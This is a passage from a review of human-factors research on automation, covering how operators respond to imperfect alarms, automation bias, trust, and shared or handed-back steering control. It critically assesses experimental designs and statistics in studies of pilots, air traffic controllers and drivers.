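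In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with a conflict-detection aid. When the aid worked, controllers did better with it than without it (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The unreliable condition always came last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. The experiment mainly compares having an aid with having none, so it is weak evidence on whether a higher degree of automation makes recovery worse.

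Both sides cite two studies of people controlling several uncrewed aircraft. One had six participants and the other had three at each level of automation, too few to support much of a conclusion. Endsley points to trends in the predicted direction (p = 0.16 and p = 0.07), while Jamieson and Skraaning count the lack of significant effects on situation awareness as evidence against the model.

Results from railway signalling are more favourable to automation. In an experiment published in 2015, Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson compared three levels of automation for routing trains in a signalling simulation. Signallers set every route themselves at the lowest level, trains followed predefined paths at the middle level, and automation set routes from the timetable at the highest. Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions,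 and their performance varied least at the highest level.

The route-setting system keeps working while trains run late, so a disrupted service is not the same as failed automation. The study still shows that more automation need not make unusual conditions harder for professionals. Balfe and colleagues also thought the middle level of automation could provide much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

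### Evidence from 2025

Research in 2025 supported one part of the prediction and weakened another. In the air traffic experiment described earlier, Griffiths and colleagues found that students with the higher-degree aid took 12 seconds longer to resolve conflicts the aid missed, but did not resolve significantly fewer of them. The sample was much larger than in most experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, but the participants were again students.

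It seems less certain that automation reduces workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in mental workload between partly automated and manual driving. Partly automated cars steer and control their speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The effort of monitoring may offset the effort saved by not steering. Automation may also lower workload in some conditions and raise it in others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

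Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-offs found by Onnasch and colleagues as clear, which is fair for routine performance but too strong for the rest. More automation usually improves routine work. It can slow recovery or make errors more likely when the automation is wrong, but experiments have not established, particularly for professional crews, that each increase in automation makes recovery worse.

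Short experiments can't rule out a gradual loss of skill, so they may also underestimate the harm automation does. Manzey and colleagues note that skills decline over months or years at work, whereas their students used an aid for only a couple of hours. *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation* describes a study by Young, Fanjoy and Suckow in which instructors rated 110 professional pilots during simulated flights. Pilots who used automation had weaker manual flying skills and scanned their instruments less effectively. The pilots were not randomly assigned to fly with automation, however, so other differences between them could explain the result.

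The question matters for current nuclear designs. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, warn that computerised procedures that adapt to the situation could significantly affect safety by changing how operators perform. A better test of such procedures would measure both routine work and recovery, and include procedures that stop as well as procedures that give a wrong instruction. It would need about 34 crews, roughly four times as many as Jamieson and Skraaning had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions.

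## How people use alarms and advice that are sometimes wrong

In the experiments on degree of automation, the aid usually failed once or a few times. Many alarms are wrong far more often, and operators have to keep deciding whether to believe them.

In 2001 the psychologist Joachim Meyer argued that complying with an aid's alarms and relying on its silence are separate responses. If an air traffic controller's aid misses conflicts, the controller should rely less on its silence and check the traffic even when no alarm sounds. If the aid gives false alarms, the controller should comply with its alarms more slowly or not at all. If the two responses are independent, misses should not change compliance and false alarms should not change reliance.

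Experimenters study how people use imperfect alarms by giving one group an aid whose errors are mostly misses and another group an aid whose errors are mostly false alarms. They measure compliance by how quickly and how often people respond to a true alarm. They measure reliance by where people look while the aid is silent, or by how well they do another task at the same time.

### Gauges on a simulated uncrewed aircraft

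Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft, searched for targets on the ground and monitored the aircraft's systems. In some conditions they had an aid. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

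Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking in a related experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They gave 39 student pilots ten system failures to detect. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth had an aid that missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers called both imperfect aids 60 per cent reliable, counting four errors against ten failures and leaving out the long periods when the aids were correctly silent.

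| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the target-search window in quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

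Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but when an alarm sounded, they looked as promptly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to look. Both patterns fit Meyer's account. But the false alarms also seem to have reduced reliance, because these pilots looked at the gauges about twice as often in quiet periods as pilots with the perfect aid.

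When they were busy, pilots with either unreliable aid detected far fewer failures than pilots with no aid. However, each pilot faced only ten failures, and the reported statistics imply that most of the analyses covered about 30 of the 39 pilots.

### False alarms can damage both responses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) used many more errors and a more sensitive measure of reliance to get a clearer answer. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge deliberately made hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. The experimenters told students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which way it erred.

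The two imperfect aids were each right on 60 per cent of trials. One sounded on all 40 trials with a failure, but also on 32 of the 40 without one. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers measured tracking error only in the seconds before any failure or alarm, when students who relied fully on the aid would have ignored the gauge.

| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms only | Misses only |
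|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error before any failure or alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Time to respond to a failure when the aid sounded | 0.91 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Sensitivity to failures, d' | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

(The response time in the "no aid" column covers the corresponding failures without an alarm. The published text gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, but it also reports that the perfect aid helped, so they appear to have been swapped.)

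Misses affected only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures tracked less well than students with the perfect aid, but they responded to true alarms just as fast. False alarms affected both reliance and the response to alarms. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked much worse than students with the perfect aid while the aid was silent, which is surprising because their aid never missed a failure and they could depend on its silence.

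Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to see the whole aid as error-prone. They also consider whether students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. The experiment's design makes this quite likely, because the false-alarm aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds in. A student could be almost certain that an alarm was coming and would need checking, and so could sensibly look early without distrusting the aid's silence. An experiment with fewer alarms could separate the two explanations.

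Later studies tried to make false alarms and misses equally noticeable. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) cite earlier evidence suggesting that people could still use an aid less if it gave false alarms than if it missed targets, even when the two kinds of error looked alike. They used a simulated baggage-screening task to test whether people prefer an aid that errs in the same direction as they do, and found no such tendency.

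In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) also matched the errors, using a simulated drone task with 68 people and a collision-avoidance aid. People complied more with the aid that missed collisions and relied more on the one that gave false alarms, as Meyer predicted. This doesn't fully settle the dispute, because false alarms could also reduce reliance, but by less than misses do.

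### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Experiments usually contain far more dangerous events than real work does, and this changes what an alarm is worth. Suppose 1 per cent of aircraft pairs are on course to come too close. A conflict aid sounds for 95 per cent of the dangerous pairs (its hit rate) and for 5 per cent of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). For 10,000 pairs, the results would be:

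| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pairs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe pairs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16 per cent. In general, if p is the proportion of dangerous cases, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

Share of alarms that are true = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

With p at 50 per cent, as in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 95 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be correct. A controller who treated its alarms the same way in both settings would be making a mistake in one of them.

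Silence, however, is very informative when danger is rare. Only 5 of the 9,410 silent cases are dangerous, or about one in 1,900. A controller who relies heavily on this aid's silence but is slow to comply with its alarms is therefore responding sensibly to its design.

Whether it makes sense to ignore an alarm altogether depends on how much harm a missed event does compared with a needless response. Acting on all 590 alarms means about five needless actions for every useful one, so it is better than ignoring them all if a conflict does more than about five times as much harm as a needless turn. A conflict between aircraft does that much harm, but a minor equipment fault may not, particularly if the operator has to leave more important work to deal with it. Checking before acting is often better than either, but 590 checks also take time.

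Parasuraman and Riley blame designers for much of this problem. They argue that people commonly neglect automation because of false alarms, which often arise because designers didn't consider how rare the event was when they set the alarm's threshold. But raising the threshold makes the aid miss more real dangers. If the aid's evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, a threshold high enough to make half of its alarms true would cause it to miss about 19 per cent of dangerous pairs instead of 5.

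Another approach is the *likelihood alarm*, which indicates how probable the danger is, for example with one signal for a possible conflict and another for a probable one. *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation* (Clark, Peyton and Bustamante, 2009) reports a simulated flight task with 100 students, in which people made the most accurate decisions with likelihood alarms. Colcombe, in a dissertation on conflict alerts, found that a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms, made people worse at tracking and at a memory task, and that likelihood alerts did not reduce this effect. These results are compatible because a more informative alarm can improve decisions about the alarm and still interrupt other tasks.

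### Warnings and risk-taking

A warning can also change how much risk people take. Chen and Zhang (2025) studied this in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* with a gambling game in which each pump of a simulated balloon earns a little money, but the player earns nothing from a balloon that bursts. Players have no process to control, so the study is only indirectly relevant to operators.

In one of their experiments, 51 students started each balloon inflating and pressed a key to stop. A warning might appear when the balloon was about half full. Before each balloon, the screen showed how reliable the warning would be. Students let the balloons that didn't burst grow larger when warnings were more reliable:

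| Chance that a warning would appear | Average pumps on balloons that did not burst | Sense of control, rated from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 34.6 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Chen and Zhang conclude that reliable automation makes people take more risks, partly because it makes them feel more in control. A simpler explanation is that students could use the warning to estimate when the balloon would burst. It appeared at 45 to 55 per cent of the balloon's capacity, so a balloon with a warning at pump 30 would burst between pumps 55 and 67. Anyone who had learned this could safely continue past pump 50. The number of burst balloons did not differ significantly between the three levels, which also suggests that students were using better information rather than accepting more danger.

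The evidence about feeling in control is even weaker, because students rated that feeling after each balloon. Letting a balloon grow large without bursting it could have made them feel in control, rather than the feeling leading them to let it grow.

In Chen and Zhang's other experiments, participants took less risk when the computer did more. In one, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps when they pressed the key for each pump, but 14.8 when the computer continued pumping after the first press. However, the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds and students had to stop it in time, so they may have stopped early to allow for their own reaction time.

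### Automation bias

Some aids recommend what to do rather than only sounding an alarm. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on such advice instead of looking for information oneself. It can lead to an *error of omission*, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, or an *error of commission*, in which someone follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it. Both errors can occur together when an aid directs attention to the wrong place.

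Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students tracked a moving circle with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

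Over eight trials, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. To create opportunities for errors of omission, the experimenters had the aid give no prompt for six events, such as a gauge moving into the red. For errors of commission, they had it give six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. Students without the aid faced the same events, which showed how many events students would notice unprompted.

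| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught out of the six the aid did not announce | 3.56 (59%) | 5.82 (97%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's first figure as 65 per cent, but the reported average of 2.44 misses works out to 59 per cent, which also fits the overall scores.

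The comparison on the six unannounced events is strong evidence that the aid made people less watchful, since both groups had the same gauges and other work. Its users did not think it was perfect, estimating that it announced 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Skitka writes that the people who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but in the report's correlations, people who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds.

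The experiment does not fully support the claim in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that the results should "set off alarm bells of concern about modern cockpit design". The aid improved overall accuracy by five percentage points, and whether that was worth the extra misses depends on which events matter most. The experiment counted every event equally, but in an aircraft one missed fire would outweigh many correct button presses. The participants were also students with brief training.

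The experiment had no comparison group for errors of commission, because people without the aid received no instructions to follow. It therefore can't show whether people obey a mistaken computer more readily than a mistaken colleague. Moray and Inagaki's objection to the word "complacency" also applies to "bias", because the experimenters did not establish how often people should have checked the gauges while also operating a joystick.

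Critics also disagree about whether automation bias has one cause. In the life-support experiments described earlier, some students followed a wrong diagnosis without checking it, while others opened all the relevant readings but did not take in what they showed. Someone might also notice that the readings contradict the diagnosis and decide that the aid is probably right. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish accounts that treat the bias as a mental shortcut from accounts that treat it as too much trust. These explanations suggest different remedies, and an experimenter can't tell which explanation applies by counting errors alone.

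Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each. Neither working in pairs nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction significantly changed either kind of error. Training people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not affect omission errors. This difference makes sense, because people who receive an instruction have something specific to check, but without one they have no sign of when to check.

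### Does trust cause people to use automation?

People do not always use automation they trust, so designers cannot predict its use from a questionnaire about trust alone. In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where pumps and a heater had to bring a liquid to the right temperature. Operators could control each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and could switch between the two. The experimenters introduced faults, and operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

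In the 1992 experiment, trust depended on its earlier level as well as on recent faults and the plant's performance, so it took time to recover. In the 1994 experiment, trust alone was not enough to predict what operators did. They generally chose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. A model based on these two ratings and each person's leaning towards automatic or manual control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the three controllers.

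This is good evidence that the two ratings together predict use. It is weaker evidence that trust causes use, because Lee and Moray controlled the faults but only measured trust. An operator who sees a pump deliver the wrong amount has a direct reason to switch to manual control, and will also give a lower trust rating. The rating could then predict the switch even if trust did not contribute to it. Operators may also adjust their ratings to fit choices they have already made.

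An experimenter could tell operators, at random, that the same controller had a good or a poor record, and then compare their choices. Any difference would be caused by what they were told. But that information would change what operators expected the controller to do as well as how much they trusted it, so the experiment couldn't show whether a feeling of trust affects choices beyond the effect of a belief about reliability.

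In the drone task, Jackson and colleagues found that people complied more with one unreliable aid and relied more on the other. Trust fell by similar amounts with both, so overall trust can't explain the opposite changes in behaviour.

The sonar experiment with sleep-deprived naval personnel, described earlier, separates trust from use even more clearly. Operators had to accept or reject each of the aid's cues, so Smith and colleagues could measure compliance directly. They built the aid to perform like existing systems, including machine-learning tools that recognise objects in images.

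| Measure | Alert | After midnight | The next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the aid, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| False cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |

Operators did not reject more of the aid's correct cues as their trust in it fell. A Bayesian analysis favoured no change in these rejections by nearly 10 to 1. The analysis was inconclusive about whether acceptance of false cues changed, so a small change there remains possible. Operators could examine the sonar images themselves, so they could judge each cue separately from their general opinion of the aid.

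While alert, operators found about 79 per cent of the main targets with or without the aid. In an earlier study by the same group, operators had also kept up their performance through a sleepless night without the aid, so Smith and colleagues credit the operators' expertise.

Each simulated stretch of seabed contained five objects of the main target type, but naval operators can search an entire real data set without finding a threat. On such a mission, a much larger share of the same aid's cues would be false, and operators who had learned this might reject many more cues.

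## What happens when control is shared, handed back or reallocated

An operator who doubts an aid's advice can ignore it, but some automation acts on the controls directly. In *shared control*, a driver and an automatic system turn the same steering wheel at the same time, and the driver has to judge when to resist the system. In a *handover*, the system has been steering alone and the driver takes the wheel back, but may first have to notice that something is wrong. In *adaptive automation*, tasks move between person and machine as conditions change. A computer might monitor the fuel gauges during a busy approach and return them to the pilot afterwards, so the pilot has to remember which tasks the computer is doing.

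### Steering against a motor

The usual form of shared steering is *haptic*, meaning that the driver feels it. A motor on the steering column applies a torque, or turning force, and the wheel responds to the sum of the torques on it:

J × acceleration + B × speed = driver's torque + motor's torque + road's torque

J is the inertia of the wheel and everything attached to it, B is the damping that slows its movement, and the road's torque comes up through the tyres.

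The driver's arms and the motor both act roughly like springs, pulling the wheel harder the further it is from an intended angle. Let the driver's intended angle be θ₁ and the automation's θ₂, and let k₁ and k₂ be the stiffness of the two springs. If we ignore the road, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

θ = (k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂) / (k₁ + k₂)

When a driver and an automated system steer the same wheel, the driver can take more authority by tensing their arms and give it up by relaxing, without pressing a button. For example, if the driver intends to turn the wheel 10 degrees to the left and the automation's target is 2 degrees to the left, the wheel settles at 6 degrees when both are equally stiff. If the driver tenses until their arms are three times as stiff as the automation's motor, it settles at 8. Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control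 Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, give a fuller version of this relation and define authority by comparing the driver's resistance to movement with the automation's.

Taking a weighted average of the driver's and the automation's plans can produce a bad plan even when both are sensible. If the driver intends to pass an obstacle on the left and the automation's path goes to the right, the average leads straight into it. When Izadi and colleagues simulated this kind of conflict with a motor of fixed stiffness, the two commands cancelled out and the wheel hardly turned. Making the motor less stiff during a conflict solved this in the simulation, which involved no real drivers. But a less stiff motor also does less to prevent a driver's mistake.

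Designers usually set the motor's torque by how far the car is from a target path. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement*, used this rule:

motor's torque = K × (0.19 × distance error + 3.8 × heading error)

The system predicts the distance error 0.3 seconds ahead and the heading error 0.7 seconds ahead. K sets the strength of the guidance, so halving K halves the torque for the same errors. A designer can also change how stiffly the motor holds the wheel around the automation's chosen angle, which affects how hard the automation is to override. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) gives the usual name for this forcefulness, the *level of haptic authority*. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, Petermeijer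 and colleagues, 2018) reports that designers have guidelines for the torques but not for this stiffness, which they usually keep constant.

### When the guidance stops

Shared control makes routine driving more accurate, but *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* argues that road safety depends more on what happens when the guidance is unreliable or suddenly stops. In a simulator experiment that measured both, 32 people drove an empty single-lane road at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour, once with each of five steering systems. One gave no guidance, two guided continuously at different strengths, and two stepped in only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning just before a curve. The experimenters compared how people drove this curve with how they drove an identical one near the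 start.

| Measure | No guidance | Guidance only beyond 0.5 m | Continuous guidance | Continuous guidance at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.23 m | 0.21 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |
| Workload (TLX, out of 100) | 35 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| Largest error in the early curve | 0.44 m | 0.42 m | 0.34 m | 0.27 m |
| Largest error after the guidance stopped | 0.46 m | 0.46 m | 0.56 m | 0.68 m |

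(The table leaves out the second system that stepped in only near the half-metre limit, because it also produced no clear after-effect.)

Drivers with the strongest guidance steered best while it worked and worst after it stopped, as the lumberjack effect would predict. Only the double-strength system left drivers steering significantly worse than with no guidance. The limited systems probably did no harm because they had helped so little. With the limited system in the table, drivers were beyond the half-metre limit only 2.8 per cent of the time, and most did not notice when the guidance stopped.

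Some of the after-effect may be mechanical, because a driver who is pushing against a motor when it stops will turn the wheel too far, even if they are paying full attention. With continuous guidance, drivers who had been pushing against the motor tended to veer further towards the inside of the curve in the three seconds after it stopped.

In the 14 seconds after the strongest guidance stopped, drivers came on average within 3.7 seconds of crossing the edge of the lane, whereas unguided drivers stayed at least 5.2 seconds from it over the same stretch, so the comparison favours driving without guidance. The experimenters thought that losing the guidance was less dangerous than never having it, because unguided drivers had come within 2.4 seconds of the edge earlier in the drive. But that figure covers more than six minutes, which gives many more chances for a close call than 14 seconds does.

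Drivers also used each system for only about seven minutes, and the experimenters had told them it might shut down. Mars, Deroo and Charron (2014) noted that researchers still lacked studies of how drivers adapt to shared steering over longer periods.

### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compared haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation shared the wheel, with two schemes in which they took turns. In one, the driver switched the automation on and off with a button. In the other, the automation took over the steering whenever it predicted a collision. Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle past ten obstacles on each run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect two others, so each had to cover for the other.

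| Scheme | Hit when invisible to the driver | Hit when undetected by the automation | Hit when neither missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wheel | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Driver's button | 6.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Automation seizes the wheel | 28.8% | 0% | 1.5% |

Every scheme was much better than driving alone, where people hit every obstacle they could not see. But combining driver and automation also caused some new collisions. Drivers by themselves hit none of the obstacles they could see, and the automation hit none of the obstacles it detected.

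Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the shared wheel gave the best overall performance. It had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the schemes was not significant (p = 0.40). There is stronger evidence that letting the automation seize the wheel worked badly when drivers could not see the obstacle. They had no visible reason for the sudden swerve and may have resisted it. With a shared wheel, a driver can feel the motor begin to pull and let it steer.

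### Taking over with and without a warning

A silent failure comes without a take-over request, so the driver has to notice the problem from the car's movement. For example, the automation might stop detecting one edge of the lane and start following another marking on the road.

Mole and colleagues varied how much time drivers had to notice that automated steering had failed. Twenty people watched automation steer round a bend at 8 metres a second (18 miles an hour). Partway through each 15-second trial, the car began turning slightly too much or too little, without any alert. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The researchers defined each failure's severity as the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. Four failures, ranging from 2.2 to 9.6 seconds, occurred six times each. Another 24 occurred once each, to make the trials less predictable. Everyone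 completed the set twice, once while also listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

The main measure was the safety margin, the time left before the car would leave the road when the driver took over. If F is the time available at the start of the failure, the margin is F minus the response time. The fitted model for the average margin, M, and its standard deviation for a typical driver, S, was:

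M = 0.33 + 0.36F − 0.10L − 0.01FL

ln S = −2.47 + 0.96 ln F + 0.09L

L is 1 when the driver has the listening task and 0 otherwise. The model is multilevel, so all seven coefficients can vary between drivers. It also accounts for trials that ended before the driver responded, instead of discarding them.

With 2 seconds available and no listening task, a typical driver responds after 0.95 seconds and has 1.05 seconds left. When a gentler failure allows 4 seconds, the driver responds after 2.23 seconds and has 1.77 seconds left. The listening task cut the time left by about a tenth of a second. For the same time left, it also reduced the first turn of the wheel by about 12 per cent.

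The delay from listening is surprising, because a meta-analysis of warned takeovers had found that purely auditory tasks made little difference. A warning may protect drivers from this kind of distraction because they don't have to detect the problem themselves. But the meta-analysis also combined many different tasks and covered drivers who could brake as well as steer, so the warning is not the only possible explanation.

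Drivers left the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials. Mole and colleagues then used the model to simulate many new drivers, counting any takeover with less than half a second left as a departure from the road:

| Time available | Departures without the listening task | Departures with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| More than 4 seconds | About 0.5% | About 1.5% |

By the formulas above, a typical driver with 2 seconds available and nothing else to do would leave the road in less than 0.1 per cent of failures. The 1.3 per cent average must therefore come mostly from drivers who are slower or less consistent than usual. The experiment gives only a rough idea of how common such drivers are, because it had usable data from just 19 people.

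Two seconds is a realistic amount of time. If a car travelling at speed v stops turning on a bend of radius R, it drifts sideways by about (vt)²/2R in t seconds, so it crosses a lane edge at distance d after about √(2Rd)/v seconds. For a car in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane, this is 1.6 seconds on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres at 60 miles an hour, and 2.7 seconds on a gentler motorway bend at 70 miles an hour. According to the model, if surprise delayed drivers by one more second, they would leave the road in more than three-quarters of such failures.

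Mole and colleagues consider their figures a best case, because their drivers expected failures, had no traffic to deal with and looked ahead most of the time. They are probably right, but their simulator lacked the motion and engine noise that might have helped drivers notice a failure sooner. The figure for gentle failures is the least certain, because it depends on the modelling assumption that responses keep becoming more variable as the available time grows.

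The half-second limit was a substitute for a model of how people steer after taking over, because no adequate model existed yet. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) works toward one. Drivers sat in the cockpit of a production car inside a wrap-around simulator, and sensors recorded their pedal and wheel movements in the first seconds after they resumed control. Such data could replace the fixed limit with a more realistic recovery. However, the recordings begin after the driver has taken over, so they do not change the estimate of how long people take to notice a silent failure.

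### Having control and feeling in control

A driver who is legally responsible for a partly automated car may not be able to control it well enough to deserve the blame for a crash. *Meaningful human control* is a proposed standard for avoiding this. It requires that an automated system respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and that responsibility for its actions be traceable to at least one person.

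George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested whether drivers' behaviour matched their sense of control. Twenty-four people in a virtual-reality simulator repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. Each drove once by hand, then four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control, in random order. Under traded control, the automation released the steering when the driver applied more than a small torque, and gradually resumed steering once the driver had stopped doing so for a second. In every automated drive, the automation silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened.

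| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Faster, by 1.33 standard deviations |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer, by 0.35 standard deviations |
| Highest steering torque | Lower, by 0.57 standard deviations |
| Number of takeovers | Higher, by 1.37 standard deviations |
| Conflict between the driver's and the automation's torques | No significant difference |
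| Ratings of control, understanding the automation, working together, safety and trust | Higher |
| Ratings of responsibility and of the automation understanding the driver | No significant difference |

Shared control therefore did better in several ways, both in drivers' behaviour and in their ratings. But the differences in reaction time and takeovers are hard to interpret because the researchers measured them differently in the two modes. They counted a reaction as starting when the driver's torque switched off the automation under traded control, but when the driver's and motor's torques opposed each other under shared control, which can happen if a driver simply holds the wheel while the motor turns it. Time to collision does not have this problem, so its smaller difference (p = 0.03) is better evidence that shared control made the failures less dangerous. The comparisons of ratings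 were exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests.

The agreement was much weaker within each mode. George and colleagues predicted 15 relationships between particular behaviours and ratings but confirmed only one. The more the driver's and the automation's torques opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the automation understood them (p = 0.001). The automation followed a pre-recorded path and never adapted, so a well-tuned motor can apparently make drivers feel understood without being able to understand them.

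Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control (p = 0.014). Complacency could explain this. George and colleagues thought the comparison of modes contradicted that explanation, because shared control brought both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their model held the mode constant, so relaxed drivers could still have reacted later and felt more in control within each mode. Unlike Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic control analysis, the model also did not separate each person's average from changes around it. The result may also be due to chance, since it was one of 15 tests.

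Drivers reported feeling highly responsible in both modes, although they came closer to a collision under traded control. The experimenters had made them responsible from the start by telling them to intervene whenever the automation behaved unsafely. The high ratings therefore show that drivers accepted this responsibility, but not that the system gave them a fair chance to intervene successfully. Intervening may also be harder on the road than in the experiment, where drivers could soon learn that every automated drive contained a failure involving a motorcyclist.

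### Moving tasks as conditions change

Adaptive automation needs something to trigger each change:

- an event, such as a predicted collision or bad weather
- the operator's performance, such as slower reactions or drifting out of lane
- a physiological signal, such as brain activity or grip strength
- the operator's own choice, in which case researchers call the system *adaptable*.

An event that triggers a change of control is usually easy to detect, but it is a poor guide to how the operator is coping. A fall in performance is a more direct sign, but by then the operator is already in difficulty. Physiological signals might give earlier warning, although most have several possible causes. Letting operators choose when control changes avoids this guesswork but gives them another decision to make, perhaps when they are busiest. Hinss and colleagues favour automatic triggers for systems that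 respond to an operator's mental state, because they doubt that people can judge that state accurately. However, a system with poor sensors may not judge it any better.

An experiment on adaptive automation has to separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of having automation at all. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, switched tasks at fixed times. Twelve pilots flew a simulator that alternated four-minute manual periods with six-minute periods in which the computer helped find and attack targets. The pilots steered and monitored the gauges throughout. They steered more accurately when they had help, and they responded to the gauges faster when they released the weapon themselves than when the computer found and attacked the targets by itself.

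Hancock takes this as support for leaving the final decision to the pilot. But pilots using full automation also had to count the targets the automation correctly destroyed, which could have slowed their responses to the gauges. The experiment cannot show whether help would have been more useful at other times, because nobody received help according to need.

Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength of the guidance to the driver's grip, which they measured with a sensor armband. Ten young men made double lane changes in a simulator under five conditions: one in which the guidance weakened as the driver's grip tightened, one in which it strengthened, two in which its strength stayed constant, and one without guidance. Drivers finished the first lane change an average of 0.28 metres from the lane's centre when the guidance weakened with a tighter grip, compared with 0.41 metres when it strengthened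 and 0.44 metres without guidance.

Most of this difference probably came from the amount of guidance, not its timing. Drivers gripped the wheel at only about 8 per cent of their maximum strength, so the weakening rule kept K above 0.9 on average, close to the strongest constant setting of 1, while the strengthening rule kept it below 0.1. Constant guidance at full strength produced an error of 0.34 metres, not significantly different from the error with the weakening rule (p = 0.86). Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the weakening rule reduced the risk of leaving the lane compared with fixed guidance.

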